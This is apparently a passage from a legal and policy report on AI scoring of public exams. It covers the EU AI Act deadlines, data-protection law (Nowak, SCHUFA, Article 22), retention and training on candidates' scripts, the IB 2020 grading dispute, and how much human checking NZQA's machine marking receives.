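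The postponement covers the classification rules and the duties of providers and deployers. The article on registration is in another part of the Act and kept its original date. But until the classification rules apply, an exam authority seems to have nothing it must register as high-risk.

If a scoring engine was lawfully put on the market or into service before 2 December 2027, the Act generally applies to it only after its design changes significantly. If the engine is intended for use by public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

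A public exam authority that starts live scoring in November 2027 could mark three summers of exams before the duties apply to it in August 2030. If it waits until January 2028 to launch its own engine, it has to comply from the first script. An engine bought after that date may still qualify for the transition, which depends on when the supplier first released that type and model. Later copies also qualify if the design stays the same. An authority could therefore buy an older engine in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. An exam body that isn't a public authority may have no final deadline.

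Retraining could end this grace period before 2030. An authority that retrained its model before each major sitting, as NZQA plans to, would have to work out whether each new version was a significant change. The original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which is broadly one that the provider hadn't planned for and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Adding last year's scripts to the same kind of model may not qualify, but replacing the underlying language model probably would. An authority that expects to update its engine every year would be unwise to rely on having until 2030.

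Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that infer people's emotions in education, except for medical or safety reasons. This would probably rule out a speaking test that scored nervousness from a candidate's voice. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, though the Omnibus makes clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level. They may now use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or disability, to look for bias where this is strictly necessary and no other data would do. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

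The European Parliament and Council gave late standards and the slow appointment of national regulators as reasons for the delay. Standards matter because a supplier that follows an official European standard can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. More guidance is coming, including a voluntary template for monitoring systems after release, due by 2 September 2027. The Commission updated its ethical guidelines on AI in teaching in 2026. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* describes them as non-binding support for teachers, school leaders and education authorities, so they can't serve as a technical standard on marking.

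### Too heavy for exam bodies, or too light?

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems in general. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mostly give the EU more time. Lawmakers concede in the Omnibus that the compliance burden has been heavier than expected. In *EU AI Act*, the e-Assessment Association urged its members to tell the Commission how they use AI in marking and moderation, so that the final guidance would be proportionate and workable.

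Part of the problem for exam bodies is fixed costs. Documentation and risk management cost about as much for an engine that marks 300 scripts in a minority language as for one that marks 50,000 in the national language. Small companies can use simplified documentation, but a public exam authority probably does not count as an enterprise. The authorities with the smallest subjects would then have the least reason to build an engine, though they may have the most trouble finding human markers.

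The duties also apply to AI scoring but not to the human marking it would replace or check. An authority can rely on a single examiner without writing a risk assessment under the Act, but if it adds an engine that re-marks her scripts to catch mistakes, it may have to meet all the high-risk requirements. This seems to me the wrong incentive. The Commission could fix much of the problem by stating that a re-marking tool is exempt if it never supplies a mark and a person examines every flagged script.

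The opposite complaint is that no outside body has to approve an exam-scoring system. The provider decides whether Annex III covers its system, whether an exception applies, and whether the finished system complies. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric ones, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside assessment body. A lawyer named Horion, quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, calls the approach "guided compliance", in which companies and regulators settle unclear points through dialogue.

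Regulators do have the power to penalise a provider for putting its system in the wrong class, as Barnes & Thornburg, another law firm, points out. A provider that claims an exception must write down its reasons beforehand, register the system, and give a regulator the reasoning on request. But the Omnibus removed the summary of those reasons from the public register, so a teacher or parent can still find out that a supplier considers its tool exempt, and under which condition, but can no longer see why.

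Self-assessment is easier to defend when an authority buys its scoring engine. The authority will take the blame for bad results, so it has good reason to demand the supplier's test data and refuse a weak product. When it builds the engine itself, there is no buyer to make that check, and the authority signs the declaration that its own engine complies. Had the EU's rules applied in New Zealand, they would have added paperwork and a regulator with the power to intervene, but they wouldn't have required anyone independent to review the evidence before the in-house model's first live sitting.

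## Using candidates' scripts and records lawfully

Data-protection law governs what an examination authority does with candidates' answers, whether people or machines mark them. It already applies in Europe, while the AI Act's main duties for exam scoring do not yet. It covers personal data, which is any information about an identifiable person. Ireland's data-protection regulator once took the view that exam scripts generally fell outside that definition, and a trainee accountant challenged that view.

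### What the Nowak case settled

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are both personal data. Nowak had failed a professional accountancy exam in autumn 2009 and challenged the result unsuccessfully. He then asked the exam body for all the personal data it held about him, and it sent him 17 documents but withheld his script. The dispute reached Ireland's Supreme Court, which asked the EU court for a ruling.

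A candidate's answers are information about him because they show what he knows and how he reasons, the examining body collects them to judge him, and the result can affect whether he enters the profession. The examiner's comments are also about him because they give an opinion of his work.

This reasoning seems to cover nearly everything a scoring engine produces. A score of 2.73 for content is an assessment of one candidate's writing, and it may determine whether she passes. A flag that her response is off topic, or that the engine has low confidence in its score, is also information about her. Replacing her name with a number doesn't change this, because the authority keeps a record linking the two.

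The Court ruled that candidates cannot use their right to have inaccurate personal data corrected to change a wrong answer. Whether data are accurate depends on why they were collected, and an exam is meant to record what a candidate knew on the day. A wrong answer records that accurately, and improving it afterwards would make the record false. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* describes this as a limit on correcting time-related data.

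The right does help if the authority attaches another candidate's answers to her name or loses a page. Machine scoring can create similar errors. ClearPoint found in 2025 that NZQA rebuilt students' final responses from snapshots that the test platform saved every 30 seconds to five minutes, and that nothing definitively marked one snapshot as the final answer. If a rebuilt response lacked a student's last paragraph, it would be inaccurate in the Court's sense, and every mark based on it would be doubtful.

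It is harder to treat a poorly judged mark as inaccurate data. If the engine gives a 2 where most examiners would give a 3, the record that it gave a 2 is still accurate. On a narrow reading of *Nowak*, the candidate would have to challenge the mark through an appeal rather than a data-protection request. Norway's data-protection regulator took a broader view of accuracy in 2020, when it objected to the way the International Baccalaureate had calculated grades.

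### Why consent is a weak basis

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, an authority needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. Consent is a poor basis for marking exams because it must be free, and a student who needs the certificate can't refuse without giving it up. A parent's consent has the same problem, because the parent has no better alternative. Consent must also be as easy to withdraw as to give. A candidate who expected to fail could withdraw hers after the exam, and the authority would then have no basis for marking her script.

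A public authority does better to rely on its task under the law of examining candidates and awarding qualifications. It still has to show that the processing is necessary for that task. Machine scoring needn't be the only way to mark, but the authority should be able to explain what machine scoring achieves that a less intrusive method wouldn't.

New Zealand's Privacy Act 2020 has no list of legal bases. The test is whether an agency needs the information for a lawful purpose connected with its functions, so an exam authority has less reason to ask for consent. NZQA's *Protecting your privacy* still offers people a choice if NZQA can't ensure similar protection for information it stores or discloses overseas. NZQA will warn the person, who can then withdraw from the service. Someone on a mailing list can freely do so, but a student who needs the Writing assessment could lose the certificate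 by withdrawing.

### What the authority collects and how long it keeps it

An authority has to decide what it will use scripts for and tell candidates. Marking, checking marks and handling appeals are clearly part of the same purpose. Looking for signs that a student is in danger may also be justified, but it is a separate purpose and needs its own explanation.

The authority should also use no more data than each step requires. A scoring engine needs the question and the response, but not the candidate's name, school, ethnicity or disability, though NZQA holds such information for other reasons. Testing the engine for fairness does require some of these details, but the authority can keep them separate from the scoring data. According to ClearPoint, the team that ran NZQA's own fairness analysis in 2026 got the demographic data from outside the team.

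NZQA was less careful with the student numbers it passed to its reviewers. One sample file from 2025 paired these numbers with 18 students' responses, although a random number for each record would apparently have worked just as well.

Snapshots raise the same issue on a larger scale. In a one-hour test, a snapshot every 30 seconds to five minutes would produce 12 to 120 versions of a student's work, including sentences she later deleted. The snapshots are useful if her computer crashes, but once the authority has established her final answer, it has little reason to keep them unless she disputes the text or it suspects cheating.

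In *Nowak*, the Court indicated that an examining body has no obvious need to keep scripts in identifiable form once the exam is closed and nobody can challenge the result. The time limit for appeals is therefore a sensible starting point for deciding when to delete scripts. Results should be kept longer, because people may need to prove their qualifications decades later. NZQA keeps results permanently and other information until it no longer needs it, so a student can't work out when her essay will be deleted. A better schedule would give separate deletion dates for responses, snapshots, machine scores, flags and copies used for training.

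Poor security can expose candidates' private details. The European Data Protection Board's notice *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* describes a university that left documents in open Microsoft Teams folders. They contained names, national identity numbers, numbers of exam attempts and details of adapted exams. The exposure began in August 2018, and an employee discovered it in February 2024. The Norwegian data protection authority fined the university about €12,700.

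New Zealand's platform has much stronger protection. ClearPoint reports that the platform uses separate accounts for development and live scoring, limits each person's access to what they need, and has had an independent security assessment. But staff start scoring runs through Amazon's administrative console, and every manual download of responses can leave another copy of thousands of scripts that someone has to protect and eventually delete.

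### Children, and what they disclose in essays

Many candidates are children, and the GDPR requires an authority to explain its use of their data in language they can understand. NZQA's general privacy statement mentions "electronic analytical tools for processing, to inform decision making". A 14-year-old would probably not realise from this that software might mark her letter, although NZQA's separate page on AI marking is clearer. New Zealand's Privacy Act requires agencies to collect information fairly, with particular care when children are involved. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Education Sector Privacy Guidance* (2026) includes chapters on keeping learners and parents informed and on health and learning support information.

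An essay can contain far more sensitive information than an entry form. Suppose a question asks for a letter about a challenge the writer has overcome. One candidate describes her depression, another explains why his family fasts during Ramadan, and a third writes about her mother's cancer. The exam authority now holds information about health and religion, some of it about a person who never entered the exam. The GDPR gives such data extra protection, so an authority normally needs a specific law that serves a substantial public interest before it can process them. General permission to run exams may not be enough.

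Human examiners have always read such essays, but a scoring pipeline makes extra copies and may create new sensitive records, such as New Zealand's flags for harmful intent. Such a flag could harm a 15-year-old more than the essay itself, and it would be wrong if she was writing fiction. The authority should decide before the exam who can see a flag, what they must do about it and when they delete it. It can also reduce the problem simply by setting questions that candidates can answer well without revealing anything personal.

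### Suppliers and transfers abroad

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. An examination authority is normally the controller, and the companies that host its test or run its scoring engine are processors. The authority's contract with each processor must restrict the processor to the authority's instructions, require it to protect the data, and specify what happens to the data when the work ends.

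A supplier that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, and the authority needs a lawful reason to have handed the data over. TechSpot's *Denmark authorities want schools to stop sending student data to Google* describes Jesper Graugaard's complaint that Chromebooks used in Danish schools were sending his children's data to Google. About four years later, Denmark's regulator found that Google had used pupils' data for its own commercial purposes, and ordered the 53 municipalities that had chosen the product to change their arrangements. An exam authority could face a similar order if a vendor used its candidates' essays to improve a scoring engine for other customers.

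Under the GDPR, personal data may leave the European Economic Area if the European Commission considers the destination's law adequate, or if the sender puts suitable safeguards in a contract. New Zealand's Privacy Principle 12 requires comparable protection when an agency discloses information to a foreign organisation. Using an overseas host purely as the agency's agent doesn't usually count as disclosure, but the agency remains responsible for the information. NZQA's scoring platform runs in Amazon's Sydney region (ap-southeast-2), so New Zealand students' essays are processed in Australia. That may be lawful, but students should be able to find out where their essays are processed without reading a technical review.

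### Training a model on old scripts

Training a scoring engine requires scripts from past tests. NZQA disclosed in 2025 that New Zealand's first live engine was trained on scripts from September 2023, May 2024 and September 2024. The September 2023 students sat the test before NZQA's trials of machine scoring, so they are unlikely to have expected their writing to train an engine. NZQA's privacy statement says that it may use information "for training and research purposes to improve our services", but "training" could just as easily refer to staff as to software.

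Training a scoring engine on old scripts is arguably part of running exams. Examiners already practise on old scripts before they mark new ones, and senior examiners use them to keep the standard steady from year to year. Training an engine for the same exam has the same aim, doesn't change past candidates' results and doesn't require their names or schools. The GDPR allows new uses that are compatible with the original purpose. Compatibility depends on how closely the two purposes are linked, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences might be and what safeguards exist. New Zealand law allows directly related uses, and some uses in which nobody is identified.

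The opposing argument is that each candidate wrote her answers to get her own result, and that purpose ended when the result became final. Training an engine on those answers benefits later candidates and the authority. It may also take thousands of scripts, while a team of examiners might practise on a few dozen, and the engine can be copied or sold. The Court's view of retention in *Nowak* gives this argument some support.

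Australia's practice offers a little more support. ACARA, the authority responsible for the national NAPLAN tests, gave parents a separate privacy notice for a pilot whose main aim was to test new marking criteria and writing tasks rather than to assess their children. It treated test development as something to explain separately. But ACARA had to give notice anyway because it was collecting new writing, so the example doesn't show that reusing old writing needs fresh permission.

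The first argument is stronger for an engine that marks only the same exam, if the authority removes identifying details, tells candidates in advance and sets a date for deletion. It is weaker for scripts written before anyone mentioned machine scoring, and it largely fails for a product that a vendor sells elsewhere.

Suppose a candidate asks the exam authority to delete her script after it has been used to train a scoring engine. If training is part of running exams, the authority can rely on the GDPR's exception for public tasks and reply that it needs the script for the next round of training. But there will always be a next round, so this reply could justify keeping every script forever. The authority therefore needs a cut-off, such as a fixed number of sittings. If training is a new purpose, the authority should delete the script unless it has a separate justification for keeping it.

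Deleting a candidate's script doesn't remove its effect on the model, because her essay, like thousands of others, slightly changed the model's internal numbers during training. European regulators judge whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous by how likely it is that somebody could recover the data from it. A scoring model that outputs a number can't reproduce her essay, so the exam authority would have a good case for keeping the model, although it should test whether an attacker could tell that her essay was in the training set. It should also leave her script out of later training. The script's effect will then disappear at the next retraining, provided the authority starts again from the original language model each time.

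To act on a candidate's request about her script, the authority has to be able to find the script in the training data. Removing every identifier protects her privacy but may make the script impossible to find. Keeping a coded link in a separate, restricted file for a limited time seems a reasonable compromise.

An authority may send responses to an outside supplier's language model. If the supplier only scores or screens them on the authority's instructions and then deletes them, it is an ordinary processor, and nobody needs to decide whether training is a new purpose. If the supplier keeps the responses to improve a general chatbot, that training can't be justified as part of running exams, because the chatbot has nothing to do with the exam. The chatbot may also repeat passages from the responses. The authority should prohibit this use in the contract and prevent staff from pasting essays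 into a consumer product with weaker terms.

In its March 2026 response to ClearPoint's first review, NZQA wrote that its scoring model was closed, that NZQA alone held the data, and that other AI systems could not access them. But the screening step sends students' essays to Claude, another company's model. The assurance may be true of the scoring model, but a student could easily take it to mean that no other AI system would read her work. NZQA uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, which is designed to keep customers' text from the model's maker. Bedrock can send requests to other regions, so Claude may process the essays outside Sydney, even though the platform is located there.

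### The International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades

The fullest test of how data-protection law applies to calculated grades came when the pandemic stopped exams. The International Baccalaureate Organization (IB), a Swiss foundation, cancelled its May 2020 exams, which normally make up most of a student's grade. It needed another way to grade more than 170,000 students.

The IB's model combined coursework marked by external examiners, teachers' predicted grades, and a "school context" factor based on the school's past record. Cyndecka explains in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR* that everyone taking a subject at the same level in the same school received the same factor. Two students with identical coursework and predictions could therefore get different grades because they attended different schools. The IB didn't disclose how it weighted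 each part.

In July, thousands of students got lower grades than they expected, and some missed their university places. On 16 July the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research (2020) asked the IB for more detail, after letters from students and parents. Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* records that the IB denied its model was an algorithm and declined to publish it. Norway's data-protection authority, Datatilsynet, also sent the IB questions. It could act against the IB, a Swiss foundation, because Norway applies the GDPR, which covers organisations outside the European Economic Area that offer services to people within it.

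In August, Datatilsynet sent the IB a draft decision ordering it to correct the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, set out its reasoning under three principles of the GDPR:

- Fairness: students could not reasonably expect their grades to depend on how earlier students at their school had done. A strong student at a school with weak past results could lose marks for that reason alone, and schools new to the IB lacked the history of older ones.
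- Transparency: the IB had not explained the calculation well enough, given how much the grades mattered to students' futures.
- Accuracy: the school factor might not reflect what an individual student had achieved or would have achieved in the exam.

The finding on transparency is the easiest to defend, since students couldn't check a calculation whose weights they didn't know. The finding on accuracy is more open to dispute. With no exams, every grade was a prediction, and teachers at some schools predict too generously, so correcting for a school's record might have made grades more accurate on average. Datatilsynet in effect answered that a grade describes one student, and accuracy on average doesn't help a student whose grade is wrong. This goes further than *Nowak*, which dealt with records of real answers.

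The IB had until 21 August to respond. Gulf News reported in *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades* (2020) that the IB announced on 17 August that it would adjust the results using predicted grades and coursework. It promised that no student's grade would go down, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020).

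The dispute continued after the adjustment. Later that month, the law firm Mishcon de Reya asked in *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) whether Britain's regulator had to look into the model, since the IB manages its assessments from the UK. In September, Tes reported in *Legal challenge possible over IB results* (2020) that another law firm was discussing a case with parents and students. The IB changed the grades itself before Datatilsynet's deadline, and it is unclear whether Datatilsynet ever made a final order. The case is therefore useful as an example of a regulator's provisional reasoning but has little weight as a precedent.

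A scoring engine that reads only a candidate's own answers avoids most of what Datatilsynet objected to. The problem could return less obviously if, for example, an authority used schools' past results to decide whose scripts a person should check.

### Exam exemptions in Britain and state exemptions in India

*Nowak* lets candidates ask for their scripts, but national laws can restrict that right. In the UK, Schedule 2 of the Data Protection Act 2018 removes candidates' right to see what they recorded during an exam. The Information Commissioner's Office explains the rule in *Guidance for teachers and schools on students' access to information*. Candidates can still ask for marks and comments, but an authority can delay releasing them. If a candidate asks before the results come out, the authority has five months from the request or 40 days from the results, whichever ends sooner. For requests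 made after the results, the normal one-month limit applies.

The exemption for exam answers covers only what the candidate recorded, so it doesn't cover a machine's scores and flags. A British candidate could apparently use data-protection law to obtain the 2.73 that an engine gave her for content, but not the writing it scored. Exam boards may let her see the script under their own procedures. The exemption applies only to access and privacy information, so the authority still needs a legal basis, adequate security and a reason to keep old scripts.

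India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 is much more favourable to public bodies. It covers digital data, including scanned paper scripts. A state body can process data without fresh consent to perform a function under a law or, under certain conditions, to issue a certificate. The first ground fits a state exam board set up by statute well. A board without its own statute may have to rely on the second, which is subject to standards on necessity, security and retention in the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025.

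This choice affects candidates' rights, because the Act gives people the right to access and correct their data only if they consented to its processing. A board that relies on its public function therefore does not have to give candidates either right under the Act. State bodies also do not have to erase data on request or when they no longer need it. The central government can exempt chosen state bodies from the whole Act on grounds such as national security or public order, though this would be hard to justify for routine marking.

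The Act also exempts research and statistical work that follows set standards and isn't used to make a decision about the person concerned. A board might claim this exemption for training, because an old script helps to decide other candidates' marks but not its author's. It is doubtful, though, that building an engine for live marking counts as research. Processing the data of children under 18 normally requires a parent's verifiable consent, but the Rules remove this requirement for official functions and certificates in a child's interest, which probably covers school exams.

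The government brought the Act and the Rules into force in stages from November 2025. The provisions setting up the Data Protection Board, which enforces the Act, took effect immediately. Those on consent managers, services people use to control their permissions, were due to follow in November 2026, and the main duties in May 2027. On that timetable, most of the spring 2027 school exams will be over before the main duties begin, but those duties will apply to any scripts that boards keep using afterwards.

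| What a candidate can ask for | EU | UK | India, after the main duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own answers | Yes, unless national law restricts it | No | A summary of her data, if the board relied on consent |
| Marks and comments | Yes, unless national law restricts it | Yes, sometimes after a delay | A summary of her data, if the board relied on consent |
| Deletion of an old script | Often, once the authority no longer needs it | Often, once the authority no longer needs it | Not from a state body |

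Indian candidates can also turn to the Right to Information Act. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that it entitled them to inspect their answer books, although the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 has since widened the earlier law's exemption for personal information.

### The impact assessment, and what New Zealand has published

The GDPR requires a data-protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people. Machine scoring of a public exam almost certainly qualifies, since it uses fairly new technology to evaluate large numbers of people, many of them children, and the results have serious consequences. The authority must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to candidates, and say how it will reduce them. If a high risk remains, the authority must consult the regulator before processing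 starts.

A useful assessment of a scoring pipeline would follow the data through every step, listing each copy of a response, the company holding it and its deletion date. It would also explain what happens when a candidate writes about abuse, and whether old scripts will be used to train the next model. The authority should update the assessment when the pipeline changes, for instance when it replaces a vendor's engine with its own.

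New Zealand's Privacy Act doesn't generally require a privacy impact assessment, but NZQA's own rules for the project do. In its first review, in 2025, ClearPoint found that the privacy documentation was incomplete. Its August 2026 review reports that NZQA has since updated its requirements to include a privacy impact assessment. ClearPoint also received a privacy threshold analysis, a shorter exercise that normally determines whether a full assessment is needed. ClearPoint's list of documents doesn't include a completed impact assessment, and it didn't review privacy itself.

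NZQA's page on AI marking links to four technical and statistical reviews but to no privacy assessment. *NZQA's Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (NZQA, 2025) describes, in more general terms, a framework and toolkit that take account of security, data ethics and data sovereignty. In briefing material for the education minister, NZQA also mentioned steps to protect Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should have authority over data about them, but did not describe the steps.

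A communications plan that NZQA released in 2025 rated public worry about privacy and accuracy as a medium risk. NZQA planned to respond by publicising the trials, the human oversight, the safeguards on its website chatbot and its AI principles. A student would not learn from any of these how long NZQA keeps her essay or whether it will be used to train the next model.

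## When human checking is enough

NZQA tells the public that people oversee its machine marking, and in May 2026 people marked about 30% of the Writing scripts. Whether that is enough depends on what the checking is for. To catch as many wrong results as possible, it makes sense to give markers the scripts where mistakes are most likely or most harmful. But European data-protection law applies to each candidate separately, so a result that no person checked isn't a human decision, even if people checked other students' scripts.

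### Solely automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces this idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from judging people's behaviour by automated processing alone.

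The article applies when software alone makes a decision that has serious effects. An exam result that can leave a student without her certificate is serious enough. A pass probably counts too, because a legal effect doesn't have to be a bad one.

The leading ruling is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it hadn't decided anything, because the lender chose whether to lend.

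The Court disagreed. Banks refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low, so producing the score was itself the decision. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the customer would have nobody to ask for an explanation, since the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have to. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, notes that treating the score as the decision was the difficult step in the case. Nobody disputed that software produced the score or that refusing credit was the kind of decision Article 22 covers.

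Suppose an engine gives a candidate 24 marks, the cut score is 25, and nobody reads her script. After *SCHUFA*, it would look weak for the exam authority to argue that people decided her result by setting the cut score. Once the cut score is fixed, 24 marks always means a fail, so the engine's marks determine her result even more firmly than a credit score determines whether someone gets a loan.

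The ruling could also matter when examiners confirm machine marks. If examiners accept nearly all the marks, a court might conclude that the engine is making the decisions. But examiners who read every response carefully would also accept nearly all marks from a very accurate engine, so a high acceptance rate proves little by itself. The Court set no threshold for the acceptance rate, and its reasoning relied partly on the scorer and the lender being separate organisations.

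Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if no candidate complains. Rijo notes that the European Commission has since tried to change that reading. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and sets suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Consent is as weak a basis for automated decisions as it is for marking in general. A private exam body might rely on its contract with candidates, but it would have to explain why automated marking is necessary when people have marked the same exam for years. A public authority therefore needs a law that authorises the automated decision and protects candidates, and a statute that only requires it to run exams probably isn't enough.

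The legal position is harder for school exams because many candidates are children and some write about sensitive subjects. The GDPR's introductory text says that an automated decision of this kind "should not concern a child". That text guides interpretation but creates no rule, so it doesn't clearly ban automated marking of 15-year-olds, though any law allowing such marking would have to address the point. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as information about health. If a candidate writes about her depression, the engine processes that information, even though it is meant to score only her writing. An authority could reasonably argue that her mark isn't based on her health. Giving such essays to human markers would avoid the argument, but to find them, software might first have to search every essay for health information.

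Regulators enforce the rule. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts without adequate human review or proper information, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber said it would appeal. An exam authority is very different from Uber, but a fail that blocks a certificate is also a decision with major consequences for the person.

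### Britain's replacement for Article 22

Britain has replaced its version of Article 22 with a more permissive rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* became law on 19 June 2025, and section 80 of the Act put new Articles 22A to 22D into the UK GDPR. Section 80 took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Magrath's table of commencement dates, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The lawyer Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules don't apply to earlier decisions. Summer 2026 was therefore the first main exam season under them.

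Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". An organisation may generally make serious decisions this way if it tells people about them and lets them comment, get a human to intervene, and contest the outcome. If the decision uses sensitive data, the organisation also needs either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract that makes the decision necessary or a law that requires or authorises it.

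A British exam authority could therefore meet this part of data-protection law while releasing marks that nobody had checked. In England, doing so would still break Ofqual's rule against using AI as a sole marker.

Subject to Parliament's approval, ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement. They could specify, for instance, whether a trained examiner's confirmation of a machine mark is enough.

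### What makes a check meaningful

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then Britain's data-protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules for automated decision-making (ADM) in March 2026. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) lists awarding grades among the decisions that may have a significant effect. The consultation closed in May. The Information Commission replaced the ICO on 30 September, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" on 13 November, so the details may change.

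Under the draft, the person involved must be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to change it. Before the organisation applies the decision, they must understand the system's output and its limitations and take the relevant information into account. For an exam, that means a competent marker reads the response, judges it against the mark scheme, and can change the mark before the exam authority releases the result.

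Markers can't check scripts properly without enough time. In May 2025, NZQA used 43 markers to check 20,128 scripts, an average of 468 each. If a script with two pieces of writing takes ten minutes (an illustrative figure), that is 78 hours of marking per person. Marking all 55,000 or so scripts would take the same team about 213 hours each. At two minutes a script, it would take about 43 hours each, but the markers would hardly be reading the scripts. An authority should publish how long its markers have for each script, because the number of scripts checked is a poor measure of how well they were checked.

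According to the draft, designing the system doesn't count as human involvement in a particular decision because it happens long before the decision, and entering the data doesn't count either. By the same logic, training the engine on human marks wouldn't count, and a final manual check of the results would count only if the person doing it could read and re-mark the script.

An appeal comes too late to turn an automated decision into a human one, though it may provide one of the required safeguards.

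In the ICO's view, software that only applies a rule a person has already set isn't making a decision. Its example is a shop that decides which payment cards to accept. As with Ofqual's rules, this probably covers a multiple-choice scanner but not an essay-scoring engine.

Organisations may easily overestimate how much their staff are involved in decisions. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* reports the ICO's conclusion that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are probably making solely automated decisions.

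### New Zealand's unread scripts

In New Zealand's May 2026 sitting, a candidate whose machine total was four marks below the expected cut score could get a Not Achieved without anyone having read her writing. This would happen if the software raised no flag and gave her no extreme marks.

Under the European rule, a student's result would be a solely automated decision if no marker checked her script, even if people had designed the selection and deliberately left out scripts like hers. NZQA could reasonably say that it had directed its markers to scripts where they were more likely to be useful, but that would not change how the rule classifies her result. The ICO's draft also rejects "ad hoc spot-checking" because it leaves some decisions unchecked. The same objection applies to NZQA's selection, although it was systematic.

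Dong and Darr describe how NZQA chose the scripts for human marking.

| Group | Scripts, roughly | Why people marked them |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the software | 5,500 | Off-topic text or a safety concern |
| Extreme marks | Up to 1,000 | The engine sees few 1s and 4s, so it has less to learn from |
| Near the expected cut score | 10,000 | A small error could change the result |
| All others | 38,500 | Not selected |

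The first three groups add up to about 16,500 scripts, or 30% of the total. In NZQA's May 2025 selection, people also marked both pieces of a student's writing if either one qualified for human marking, so a script couldn't pass or fail on a mixture of checked and unchecked writing.

The meaning of a low-confidence flag also seems to have changed. In 2025 the vendor's engine flagged a response when it had low confidence in its own score, for example because the response was very short or repetitive. In 2026 the flags came from the separate screening model, so the scoring engine could mis-score an unusual but relevant essay without triggering a flag. Large errors of this kind seem rare. Among 129,624 comparisons between human and machine marks for a single element, about 254 differed by two marks or more, and 19 by three or four. Dong and Darr thought the cases without a low-confidence flag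 were particularly worth investigating, and found three rare cases to send to NZQA for review.

About a quarter of the responses flagged in September 2025, 1,360 in all, were empty. Dong and Darr recommend removing these automatically, which would leave room for scripts that need a marker's judgement.

The other 70% of students, whose scripts only the machine marks, have little specific legal protection. New Zealand's Privacy Act has no equivalent of Article 22, so NZQA didn't need a special law before it let the machine's marks stand. A human mark overrides the machine's, but that rule doesn't help these students because no person marks their scripts. They can ask their school to use the results confirmation process, or resit.

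Their main practical protection is distance from the cut score, and a simple calculation gives an idea of how much protection that is.

### How far from the cut score is safe?

The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of NZQA's error rate. Suppose that human and machine totals are equal on average, and that the differences between them are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.2 marks. If the machine's total is *d* marks from the cut score, the chance that a human marker's total would fall on the other side is Φ(−*d*/*s*), where *s* is the standard deviation and Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*.

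When a result is one mark from the cut score, the probability that a human marker would reverse it is Φ(−0.83), or about 20%. At three marks, the probability falls to Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6%.

The figure of 1.2 comes from Dong and Darr's review, where it is the typical difference for one piece of writing marked out of 16. A student's result depends on two pieces, marked out of 32 in total. If the errors on the two pieces are unrelated, the standard deviation for the total is 1.2 × √2, or about 1.7. If the engine makes the same error on both, perhaps because it scores the student's style too low, the standard deviation is 2.4.

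| Distance from the cut score | Standard deviation 1.2 | Standard deviation 1.7 | Standard deviation 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 20% | 28% | 34% |
| Three marks | 0.6% | 4% | 11% |

These differences matter when there are many scripts. If 5,000 unread scripts were three marks from the cut score, a human marker would reverse about 30 results at the rate in the first column and about 190 at the rate in the second.

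The engine also marks slightly low, by an average of 0.29 marks per piece. Allowing for this bias and assuming errors are unrelated, a student three marks below the cut score has about a 7% chance that a human marker would have passed her, while a student three marks above has only a 1.5% chance that a human would have failed her. An authority that can check only a limited range of scores should therefore check further below the cut score than above it, unless it corrects the engine's bias first.

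The real risk could be lower, because Dong and Darr measured the differences on scripts that NZQA chose because they were difficult or borderline. It could be higher for some students if passing requires a minimum mark for each element, as it did in 2023, since a student with a comfortable total can still narrowly fail on accuracy. And the human mark isn't always right, so some of these reversals would replace a correct result with a wrong one.

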